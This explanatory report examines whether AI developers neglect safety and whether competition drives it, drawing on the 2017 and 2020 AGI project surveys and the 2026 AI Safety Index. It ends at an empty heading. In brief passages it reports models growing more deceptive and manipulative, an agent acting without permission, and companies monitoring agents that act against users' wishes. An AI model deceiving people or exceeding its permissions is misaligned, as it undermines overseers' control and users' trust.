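# Competition between AI developers and the neglect of safety

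## What the claim says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, as people can. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was far from AGI because it could do almost nothing except play chess. Some companies, university groups and private enthusiasts are trying to build AGI, and many of them hope to use it against problems such as poverty and disease. Researchers who study its risks fear that people could lose control of it, and that in the worst case it could cause human extinction. The outcome would depend heavily on how careful the builders had been. Many of these researchers think that most builders take too little care, and that competition between them is a main reason.

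Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) stated the first half of this view in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*: "Most projects are not active on AGI safety issues." They added that some projects openly dismiss the concern and that some others put real weight on safety. For the second half, they drew on earlier writers who had described a collective action problem, in which the projects as a group do better if all of them keep a high safety standard, but each has an interest in skimping on safety to win. The three researchers looked for signs of safety work at each project but did not try to measure how much more there would have been without rivals.

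In this debate, safety work means effort to stop an AI system from causing serious harm. It includes alignment research (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend), tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards against misuse, security against theft of the model, and the rules a company uses to decide whether to go ahead. Capability research is work to make a model stronger. The two overlap. A method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably makes some accidents less likely and also makes the model easier to sell, so two companies could classify the same kind of team differently.

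### Three statements to test

The claim runs together three statements that need different evidence:

- Most projects that aim at AGI do no dedicated safety work.
- Some developers reject the concern about safety altogether.
- Competition lowers the safety effort of developers who would otherwise do more.

Anyone can test the statement about neglect by listing the projects and looking at what each one does. Rejection of the concern is even easier to document, because people who think it mistaken usually say so in public. The statement about competition is much harder to test, because it compares what a developer does with what the same developer would have done without rivals. Nobody can observe that second case, so researchers have to study it indirectly, through formal models, experiments, and how companies behave when competitive pressure changes.

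Developers can neglect safety for reasons other than competition, so proof of neglect does not show that competition caused it. A programmer who works on AGI alone in the evenings may do no safety work for lack of time. A professor who is sure that no machine will ever outsmart people has no reason to spend a grant on preventing it, with or without competitors. Competition can also reduce safety work at a developer that does not neglect it. A company may employ hundreds of safety researchers and still do less than it would without competitors.

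Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, similarly distinguish racing from indifference, in which a company knows of a danger but goes ahead because the sales are worth more to it than the likely penalties. Their examples include the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could explode in a rear-end collision. Ford calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall, and kept building the car. Ford had competitors, but a monopolist could have made the same calculation with the same result. Grey and Segerie also think that competition can contribute to indifference, so the two causes will often be hard to separate in practice.

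### What "most" counts

What "most" means in the statement about neglect depends on what is counted. Fitzgerald and colleagues found hobby projects that took up less than one person's full time and others with teams of more than a hundred, and they suspected that a few large projects might account for much of the progress. Suppose that nine hobbyists each work on AGI alone and do nothing on safety, while a tenth project is a company with 1,000 employees, 50 of them on safety. Then 90% of the projects do no safety work, but more than 99% of the people belong to a project that does some, and about 5% of the people work on safety themselves. All three figures are correct, so a writer can make the field look reckless or responsible by choosing one without saying so.

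The best way to count neglectful developers depends on where one thinks the danger lies. If the main worry is what the first AGI will be like, it makes sense to weight each project by its chance of getting there first, and hobbyists can be ignored. But if any developer that reaches a dangerous level of capability could cause a disaster, a careless project slightly behind the leaders matters nearly as much as a careless leader, because it will reach the same level a little later. Weighting by today's capability would understate its importance. For most purposes, the useful measures are probably the share of neglectful developers among the dozen or so at or near the front, and how much each of those dozen does about safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine companies, comes close to this. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns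 on the risks of AI, chose the companies mainly for the strength of their past or present models, and partly to include companies from North America, Europe and Asia.

Both kinds of count are limited by what projects disclose, and a project may do safety work without publishing anything about it. Fitzgerald and colleagues labelled a project "unspecified" on safety when they found too little information to judge, and they warned that public data may overstate the neglect. The Future of Life Institute has the same difficulty with far richer organisations, and concedes that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice. For example, companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting a model's parameters from theft. Four of the nine companies (xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not return the institute's questionnaire in 2026.

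Published information can also make a developer look more careful than it is. The Future of Life Institute cannot check individual company statements and has to assume that official reports are truthful, and Grey and Segerie warn of "safety washing", in which a company advertises its commitments but cuts corners on its tests. If a large company that employs safety staff publishes nothing about safety, that is evidence, though not proof, that it has little to report, because its customers, regulators and possible recruits would like to hear about such work. Silence from a two-person start-up is weaker evidence, since it may never have got round to writing a web page about safety.

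### Who the developers are

In December 2026 the leading AI developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, followed by Meta, xAI (now called SpaceXAI), Amazon, the French company Mistral, and a group of Chinese developers that includes Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi. Amazon, Mistral and most of the Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

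The ranking of the leading AI developers changes often, and the gaps between them are small. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77*, from July 2026, described OpenAI as "racing intensely with Anthropic". OpenAI's new model had just scored 45.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, against 46.8% for Anthropic's. New models from Meta and xAI that month were about level with versions of Claude and GPT from earlier in the year. By August xAI had released another model, and *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (Hall, 2026) reports that the company rated it on a par with the summer's leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

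Moonshot then came closer to the lead than any open-weight developer before it. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55 on an index of general ability. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) compares this with 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for three other models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi also scored higher on the index than the latest models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta.

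Being careful takes a developer time, but a model's score gives little indication of how far behind it is in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) converts scores into days. It takes each open-weight model's score on an index built for comparisons over time and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the first closed model to reach its score. The lag grows with every day that a developer releases nothing new, and Kimi's had been 64 days when Moonshot published the model's parameters on 4 November.

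Three months is at the short end of the estimates. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* gives four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see and so cannot train on. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores with unreleased models earlier, in which case their real lead is longer than it appears.

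Even so, the lead is short enough for a delay to matter. A leading developer that spends two extra months testing a model before release would give up two thirds of a three-month lead, but only about a twentieth of a three-year lead. The gaps among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are smaller than three months on most of these measures, so the same delay could mean losing first place. In formal models of the race, closely matched rivals are also a source of risk.

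### Why rivals may all take less care than they want

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, has a few terms for this situation, which can be explained with an everyday example. Two pizza shops are on the same street, and each owner decides whether the delivery riders keep to the speed limit. If both shops' riders keep to the limit, each shop makes $300 a night. If only one shop's riders speed, its pizza arrives sooner and it takes customers from the other shop, so it makes $350 and the other makes $100. If both shops' riders speed, neither shop gains customers, the bikes wear out faster, and each shop makes $250.

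Each shop that speeds also does an average of $100 worth of harm a night to people crossing the street, and the owner pays none of it. Economists call this an externality, a cost that one party imposes on others and therefore ignores. The table shows what one owner makes in a night before and after the town requires owners to pay for the harm.

| The owner's choice | Rival rides carefully | Rival speeds |
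|---|---|---|
| Ride carefully | $300 | $100 |
| Speed, and pedestrians bear the harm | $350 | $250 |
| Speed, and pay $100 for the harm | $250 | $150 |

When pedestrians bear the harm, each owner earns more by speeding, whatever the other does. So both speed, and each makes $250 instead of the $300 each would make if both slowed down. An owner who slowed down alone would make only $100. Their position is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two arrested partners. Each partner does better to confess whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer than if both had kept quiet. A promise between the shop owners to slow down would not help much, because each would gain by breaking it.

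Once owners pay for the harm, each does best to match the rival, riding carefully if the rival does ($300 against $250) and speeding if the rival speeds ($150 against $100). There are now two Nash equilibria, one with both shops careful and one with both speeding. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each go after a hare if they doubt the other. The outcome depends on trust. With these figures, careful riding has the higher expected earnings if an owner thinks the rival is more likely than not to be careful, so a believable promise can be enough. If the town raised the charge to $200, speeding would earn less whatever the rival did, and neither owner would need to trust the other.

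Externalities can lower care even without competition. A shop with no rival might still let its riders speed to save on wages, and its owner would have just as little reason to think about pedestrians. With a rival, a careful owner also loses customers when the other shop speeds, and the claim about competition concerns this added loss.

Grey and Segerie describe the same sequence among AI companies. One company cuts its safety tests to release sooner, the others match it to protect their position, and they all end up in roughly the same competitive positions as before, with less safety than they wanted. Competition alone does not produce this. Drug companies also compete hard and under time pressure, but Grey and Segerie find that such races are rare among them because regulators can refuse approval, injured patients can sue, and doctors prefer medicines with a good record.

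Unlike the pizza shops, AI developers would bear part of the harm, because an extinction would kill their own staff and owners along with everyone else. How much this deters them depends on how likely they think extinction is, so two companies in the same race can be in different games. A chief executive who thinks it likely may be in an assurance game, and would slow down if sure that the others would too. One who thinks it unlikely, and who expects the first company to reach AGI to take most of the reward, is in a prisoner's dilemma and will press on even if a rival is careful.

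## Surveys of AGI projects in 2017 and 2020

The claim that most AGI projects neglect safety comes mainly from two surveys by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation. Its director, Seth Baum, explained in a letter at the head of de Neufville's *November Newsletter* that he made the first survey because he thought research on AGI risk had little connection with what AGI projects were doing. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum 2017) listed 45 projects in 30 countries. Three years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues, including Baum, listed 72 projects in 37 countries. They also found 25 projects that the first survey had missed, which brings the total for 2017 to 70.

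### How the researchers found the projects

For the 2017 survey, Baum went through eleven technical survey papers, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings and two online lists, and ran keyword searches on Google. Most of these sources favour groups that publish papers. The 2020 survey added Crunchbase, a database of companies; GitHub, a code-sharing site; and suggestions from readers. Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 list, 26 came from these additional sources.

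Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project as active in 2020 if it had shown any public activity since the start of 2018, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to its website. It did not have to show progress towards AGI, and it could have closed in the meantime, as Uber's AI laboratory had. They left out another 39 groups that advertised work on AGI but showed little sign of doing any, and suspected that some of these used the term to attract attention.

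The most important rule was that a group working only on deep learning and related techniques made the list only if it said explicitly that it was trying to build AGI. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, is the method behind all of today's leading models. There were too many deep learning groups to examine one by one, and they would have far outnumbered the other projects. Experts also disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. Under this rule, DeepMind (owned by Google) and OpenAI were included, while Google Brain, another AI group at Google, was left out because it focused on narrower systems. The researchers also searched seven large technology companies, including Alibaba, Amazon and Apple, and found no AGI project at any of them.

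### The four safety labels

Each project received one of four labels for its engagement with AGI safety:

- Active: it makes a dedicated effort to address safety issues.
- Moderate: it acknowledges safety issues but makes no dedicated effort.
- Dismissive: it argues that the concerns are wrong or misguided.
- Unspecified: the researchers found too little information to decide.

When a project fitted more than one label, it got the more favourable one. For example, Richard Loosemore, who led the small company Susaro, had written that the AGI doomsday scenarios were logically incoherent, but Susaro also promised systems with an unprecedented degree of built-in safety, so it was labelled active. The four projects labelled dismissive are therefore only those that fitted no more favourable label, and somewhat more developers rejected the usual worries than that count suggests.

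A project did not need to do much to count as active on safety. DeepMind and OpenAI had published safety research together, and the Czech company GoodAI reported having a dedicated safety team. But Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small American firm, also counted as active because it described its product as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. Cyc, a project that had been building a database of common-sense knowledge since 1984, counted because a partner company stated on its website that users could inspect the system's reasoning.

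The labels were not entirely consistent either. Facebook's CommAI project was labelled "moderate" because Facebook had helped found the Partnership on AI, an industry body that expresses concern about safety. Microsoft was also a founding partner, but its laboratory, Microsoft Research AI, was labelled "unspecified". Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers might interpret the same material differently, and they printed the evidence for each label so that readers could check it.

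### The counts and what silence means

The table gives the results for the three lists, all under the 2020 rules.

| Safety label | 2017, first list | 2017, extended list | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified | 26 | 39 | 38 |
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Active, as a share of all projects | 29% | 23% | 25% |
| Active, as a share of those with a known stance | 68% | 52% | 53% |

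In 2020, 18 of the 72 projects (25%) were active on safety, which supports the statement that most projects are not. But those 18 were 53% of the 34 projects with a known stance, so whether a majority neglected safety depends on what the other 38 were doing.

Neither percentage is a good estimate. The 53% is probably too high, because projects that work on safety have more reason to mention it and so are more likely to have a known stance. The 25% is probably slightly too low, because it counts every project with no known stance as inactive on safety. The headline is still very likely true of the projects on the list. For it to be false, at least 18 of the 38 projects with no known stance would have needed a dedicated safety effort that they never mentioned in public. That is hard to believe, since half of the 38 had about five full-time staff or fewer, and several seem to have been one person's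 hobby. Some of the 18 projects labeled active were also labeled generously.

The surveys are less informative about how the field changed. Between the extended 2017 list and the 2020 list, the active share rose from 23% to 25%, a difference of two projects. The gap between the two 2017 columns is larger, entirely because the extended list came from a more thorough search. Of the 33 projects in the 2020 list that Baum had already found in 2017, 13 were active on safety (39%). Of the 39 additions, only 5 were (13%). The additions were mostly small private companies and GitHub projects, and an even more thorough search would presumably have found more of them and lowered the share again. Such a search has no natural stopping point, so the exact percentage does not mean much.

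### Differences by institution and size

Fitzgerald and colleagues thought that academic projects had done relatively little about safety. They rated 19 of the 42 purely corporate projects (45%) as active or moderate on safety, against 5 of the 13 purely academic ones (38%). One more academic project with either rating would have closed the gap. Academic projects come out ahead if only dedicated effort counts, since 4 of the 13 (31%) were active according to the individual entries, against 9 of the 42 corporate projects (21%). More than half of the corporate projects rated active or moderate had acknowledged the problem without doing anything specific about it.

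Companies did not do clearly worse on safety in 2020 than university groups, which had less to gain from reaching the market first. This is evidence against commercial rivalry being the main cause of neglect that year. Many academic projects treated AGI as a scientific question about how minds work and said nothing about its dangers, a form of neglect that does not depend on competition. The comparison is only weak evidence, however. Companies have more reason to reassure the public, so their websites may make them look more careful than they are, and professors may also be competing for grants and priority.

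Size made more of a difference. The next table sorts the 2020 projects by their approximate number of full-time staff, although Fitzgerald and colleagues also considered funding, publications and other signs of size.

| Size | Active | Moderate | Dismissive | Unspecified | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 5) | 4 | 6 | 1 | 19 | 13% |
| Small-medium (5 to 15) | 7 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 30% |
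| Medium (15 to 30) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 31% |
| Medium-large (30 to 50) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Large (50 or more) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50% |

The two large projects active on safety were DeepMind and OpenAI. The two silent on it were Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, both based at the same university in Lausanne. Blue Brain was building a detailed simulation of a mouse brain, and the Human Brain Project was a European research programme with a budget of about $1 billion over ten years. They were counted as AGI projects because the researchers treated a working simulation of a brain as a form of AGI. In 2020, their silence was a reason to worry for anyone who expected AGI to come from brain simulation, but there was less reason to worry if it came from deep learning, where the two largest contenders both did safety research.

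The projects can be weighted roughly by size. If the five size classes averaged 3, 10, 22, 40 and 100 people per project, the active projects would have employed about 38% of everyone working on AGI, although they were 25% of the list. If the four large projects had 500 people each, the figure would be 45%. The surveys did not count how many of these people worked on safety.

### Links between the projects

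The surveys also found ties between projects, which were evidence against the picture of isolated teams racing each other. Marcus Hutter, who led a theoretical AGI project at the Australian National University, was on leave at DeepMind. Ben Goertzel led two of the 72 projects, and Henry Markram had started both of the brain simulation projects in Lausanne. Microsoft ran its own laboratory and had invested $1 billion in OpenAI. The United States was involved in six of the nine projects that had a base or a partner in China. Fitzgerald and colleagues took all this to suggest a community "at least in part working together towards common goals". More than half of the projects also said they wanted to benefit humanity, which the researchers thought might make them less eager to beat each other.

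Some of these links are better evidence of cooperation than others. DeepMind and OpenAI's joint safety research is cooperation on the work that a race is supposed to displace. A shared founder mostly means that there were fewer independent competitors than listed projects. Microsoft's investment linked two projects, but it also gave OpenAI money to compete with Google. Shared staff may even lead to new rivals, as when Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. The two companies are now among the closest competitors in the field.

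Fitzgerald and colleagues found that the projects new to the 2020 list had fewer links to other projects and that most did not publish their code, which they thought could indicate a more competitive field. On the extended lists, the number of projects based at least partly in private companies rose from 32 in 2017 to 39 in 2020, while the number in universities fell from 21 to 15.

### What the surveys could not see

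The researchers relied on public information and searched mainly in English, so they regarded their totals as minimums. Six projects active in 2017 were found only later, and the researchers guessed from this that about six more remained undiscovered in 2020. They also warned that their searches would miss secret military projects and that a project's public statements might differ from its real aims. Only three projects named profit as a goal, although 45 belonged wholly or partly to companies.

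The limited search in languages other than English was probably not a very serious flaw in 2020, but it would be now. The 2020 list has five projects led from China, none of them large. Today most of the leading developers of open-weight models are Chinese.

The most outdated part of the surveys is their treatment of deep learning. Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote that the landscape would look substantially different if AGI could come from deep learning, and the leading developers have since relied almost entirely on it. Of the companies now at or near the front, only Google, OpenAI and Meta (then Facebook) had a project on the 2020 list. The researchers looked for AGI projects at Amazon and Alibaba, among other companies, and found none. Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, Moonshot and DeepSeek did not yet exist. Most of the 72 projects have played little part in AI development since. The surveys are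 good evidence that people who set out to build AGI before the commercial boom mostly paid little visible attention to safety, but they cannot show how the present leaders behave.

### Later counts

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since 2020. Later studies mostly cover a short list of prominent companies, such as the nine that the Future of Life Institute grades, so they cannot show what most projects do.

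The closest thing to a count of developers is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It lists twelve companies that had published a policy on severe risks by December 2025. Sixteen companies had agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more had joined them since. So a substantial minority of the large developers that had volunteered had published no such policy a year and a half after the summit. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the content of twelve developers' policies on 65 criteria. Neither study covers the small companies and private enthusiasts that made up most of the 2020 list.

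A team led by the University of Cambridge more recently examined 30 leading AI agents, which are products that carry out tasks such as booking travel on a user's behalf. According to *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four had formal safety documents about the agent itself. This proportion is lower than the share of AGI projects active on safety in the 2020 survey, but the two are not comparable because a developer can thoroughly test the model inside an agent and publish the results without writing anything about the agent.

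A new census would also need a different rule for what counts as an AGI project. Under the 2020 rule, a deep-learning group has to say that it is trying to build AGI. According to a list on the website Keep the Future Human, DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all said so, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dislikes the term, speaks of "powerful AI" and had not explicitly said that he wanted to build it. Applied strictly, the old rule might exclude Anthropic, one of the world's leading developers.

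## How the leading companies are graded on safety

The *AI Safety Index* includes companies regardless of whether they say they are building AGI. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute started from a ranking by Arena, a website where users compare the answers of different models. It settled on nine companies, keeping DeepSeek even though it had no model in the top ten at the time. The index covers far fewer companies than the 72 projects in the 2020 survey, but it covers each in far more detail.

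### How the index works

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, in six domains:

- Risk assessment: tests of current models for dangerous abilities, by the company and by outsiders.
- Current harms: results on safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks: the content of the company's published rules on severe risks.
- Existential safety: plans and research against losing control of very advanced AI.
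- Governance and accountability: legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing: openness about models, incidents and risks, and the company's stance on regulation.

The evidence came from published documents, news reports, outside benchmarks and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts, five of them professors, then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best. They graded against a fixed standard, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

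An A is worth 4.0 points, a C 2.0 and an F 0, and a company gets a grade only if its score reaches that grade's full value. Anthropic scored 2.66, which is a C+ because a B- requires 2.7. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and xAI missed a D- by 0.05, so a small difference in grade means little.

### The results

| Company | Score | Overall | Overall, December 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
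|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D- | F | F |
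| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | F | F | F |

The overall grade combines very different kinds of danger. xAI got an F in current harms partly because its chatbot Grok reportedly produced sexual images of children on a large scale. That is a serious failure, but it is weak evidence of how xAI would handle AGI. The domains on risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety are more relevant to that question. If only those three count, the first four companies keep their places and xAI moves up from seventh to fifth, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba. DeepSeek and Mistral have an F in all three.

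### What separates a C from an F

On the reviewers' scale for risk assessment, a C means partial tests with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment. The next table compares four companies on facts anyone can check.

| | OpenAI (C) | Meta (D+) | xAI (F) | DeepSeek (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported tests on biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly standard benchmarks | No |
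| Reported tests on automating AI research | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outside testing before release | Yes | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| Technical safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | 28 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5, the model the reviewers considered, illustrate what a C+ in risk assessment involves. To see whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company gave it 350 virology problems and three questions on each of 52 laboratory procedures. OpenAI compared its answers on the procedures with those of 12 scientists with doctorates. The company also had the model try to break into 15 simulated computer networks. To find out whether AI could soon speed up AI development, it tested the model on 20 problems that had each delayed OpenAI's own research by at least a day. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5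 needed extra safeguards in biology and computer security but not yet in AI research.

xAI published benchmark results for Grok 4.1 on biology, chemistry and hacking, and reported that the model had become more deceptive and manipulative. But it assigned no level of risk to any of this and reported no test on AI research. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral reported no test for dangerous abilities at all. Z.ai published a score of 43.2% on a benchmark for finding flaws in software, but as evidence of skill, not as part of a risk assessment.

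The gap in outside testing is similar. OpenAI let several organisations test GPT-5.5 before release, including government AI testers from Britain and the United States, and gave some of them up to three weeks and a version that rarely refuses requests. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no such tests, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral have not mentioned any.

The leaders' testing also has large gaps, which is why none of them got a B in risk assessment. OpenAI's outside testers finished only after many of its employees had begun using the model, too late to prevent harm inside the company. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their testers, although they say that payment does not depend on the findings. No company had independent experts review its safety tests, and none ran an uplift trial on the model in question. An uplift trial compares how far people get towards something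 dangerous with and without the model's help. Anthropic had run such trials on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, but not on its successor.

Research output is even more uneven than testing. The Future of Life Institute counted 127 technical papers on extreme risks that the nine companies published from 2023 to May 2026, extending an earlier list by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. Anthropic published 46, Google DeepMind 40 and OpenAI 28, together 90% of the total. Alibaba published four, and xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral published none. The count doesn't measure the papers' quality, but secrecy alone would not easily explain why four companies published no such papers in more than three years.

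### Why nobody does well on existential safety

The best grade for existential safety was a D+, which means a weak strategy with vague or incomplete plans. The three leading companies did better than the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers, but the reviewers found no explicit strategy for controlling AGI even at these three. None of the nine companies has published a numerical limit on the risk that its control measures will fail.

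The leading companies have partial safety plans. OpenAI uses one of its strongest models to monitor the actions and reasoning of its internal coding agents and to alert staff when an agent seems to act against its user's wishes. Anthropic has promised to log all critical AI development inside the company and to have AI search the logs for problems. Google DeepMind's researchers propose training models to behave well and using security measures to limit the damage if that training fails. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan sensible but "entirely inadequate". Another objected to the companies' reliance on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because "detection is not prevention".

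These grades partly measure how hard the problem is. To get a B, a company needs a technical approach that is likely to prevent a catastrophe, and nobody has shown that any known approach would. A company could put half its staff on the problem and still get a D+. Such a low grade is a good reason to worry about what the leaders are building, but it is not evidence that they neglect safety in the 2020 survey's sense. The term fits DeepSeek and Mistral much better, since they have no published strategy, no plan for monitoring their own systems and no research on extreme risks.

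A company can get an F and still do some safety work. Meta failed this domain despite its nine papers, and its latest framework covers loss of control for the first time.

### Changes since the previous edition

Of the eight companies also graded in December 2025, only Meta improved its grade. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba kept theirs, and the other four companies' grades fell. OpenAI's may have fallen by only a few hundredths of a point. xAI's fell by at least 0.35 points and DeepSeek's by at least 0.53, which is too much for rounding to explain.

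The two editions are not perfectly comparable, because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one reviewer was new. The new indicators probably lowered some grades without any change in the company's practices, particularly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose chatbots feature in lawsuits over users' deaths. They cannot fully explain DeepSeek's fall, because current harms is only one of six domains and DeepSeek still got a D- there.

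The reviewers thought the field was getting worse, partly because four leading companies had weakened earlier pledges to pause. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the grades, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell acknowledged good safety work in the industry but said that "the capabilities race has become more extreme". Yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published safety papers at a faster rate in 2026, with 23 in the first five months, or about 55 a year, compared with 39 in each of the previous two years. This doesn't contradict the reviewers, since a company can do more safety research and still weaken its promises about how it will act on the results.

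### Are the grades fair?

The grades partly reward disclosure, even outside the information-sharing domain, because the reviewers could not credit a test that a company kept secret. But averaging the letter grades in the other five domains leaves the companies in the same order, except that Alibaba moves ahead of Z.ai, with which it was practically tied. The benchmarks in the current harms domain also depend much less on disclosure, because outsiders can run them, and DeepSeek and Mistral did far worse on them than the other companies. Companies could also report unpublished information in the survey, as Google DeepMind did with its whistleblowing policy.

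A second complaint is about the grader, the Future of Life Institute. Its home page lists the index next to campaigns such as "Protect What's Human", under the slogan "Fighting for a human future". Companies get credit on two of the 37 indicators for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably oppose such a ban and still be very careful about safety.

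These two indicators cannot have affected the ranking much. They are two of the ten indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights they would account for about 3% of the overall score. Nobody in the leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed the statement. Of the nine chief executives, only Zhang Peng of Z.ai signed it, and Z.ai got a D for information sharing.

The choice of reviewers is a more serious concern. The institute picked them, and some run advocacy groups of their own. It also keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether one or two very strict reviewers lowered the averages. But stricter reviewers would lower every company's grades, which would not by itself put Anthropic first and Mistral last, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the letter grades.

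In its summary of the results, the Future of Life Institute writes that competition may reward profits over safety and that it wants to offset this with "reputational pressure". This pressure depends on press coverage, which the index gets. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had come first and that the industry was failing to deal with "existential" threats.

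### A check against published frameworks

Whether a company has published a safety framework is a simpler measure that doesn't require trusting reviewers. By June 2026, five of the nine had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Seven of the nine, all but DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed the Seoul commitments, at the summit or later. Two of those seven, Z.ai and Mistral, had not published the frameworks they promised.

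The result agrees fairly well with the grades. The four companies with the best grades all have a framework, and of the five others only xAI does. METR's list of twelve companies with such policies in December 2025 includes these five and seven that the index does not cover, among them Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. Ratings by SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores the content of frameworks, would be a less independent check, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, though not its scores.

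Four of the nine companies had not met the minimum of publishing a safety framework, and a published framework can still constrain a company very little. Companies disagree about how severe an outcome must be before their frameworks cover it. One of Anthropic's two frameworks starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, and xAI's at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI's starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Few companies give numerical thresholds for the capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group, and xAI's framework does not make clear who decides.

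### Chinese developers

Two of the three Chinese companies in the index got a D- and the third got an F, though one could object that the standard is Western. American companies publish voluntary promises, while Chinese companies mostly answer to the state. They must by law register their algorithms, pass a security assessment before release and label content made by AI. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and the government can suspend a service. A company under such rules has less need to write its own framework. To account for this, the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese law for each domain.

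The objection is stronger for everyday harms than for catastrophic ones. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C- in current harms, well ahead of Meta, xAI and Mistral, and regulation may be part of the reason. But no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the extreme risks of the most advanced models. A draft standard from Shanghai lists dangers such as help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication, and a national guidance document calls for regular tests for loss of control, but neither has legal force. Hidden compliance work therefore doesn't explain the Fs in risk assessment and existential safety. DeepSeek is also subject to the same national rules as Z.ai and Alibaba, and it did worse than both.

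Z.ai is the most open of the three Chinese companies and the only one that answered the survey. It reported that it keeps records of all internal use of its models for at least 30 days, checks them for unexpected behaviour, and has an unpublished strategy for existential safety. Its safety team works mainly on the immediate safety of its products. Alibaba has published a little research. The reviewers praised it for disclosing misaligned behaviour in its models and thought it had properly handled an incident in which one of its AI agents acted without permission.

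All three companies have signed safety commitments from a research institute under China's industry ministry. The commitments ask them to set baselines for acceptable risk and to assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk fields. One reviewer dismissed the commitments as generic, and none of the companies has published its own policy based on them.

All three also release open-weight models. Outside researchers can study these models in ways that OpenAI or Anthropic would rarely allow with theirs, and DeepSeek has released intermediate versions from training. But anyone who downloads a model can train its safeguards away, and the developer cannot recall it if someone later discovers a dangerous ability. Tests before release therefore matter more for open-weight models, and none of the three companies reported any for dangerous abilities.

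### Developers without a grade
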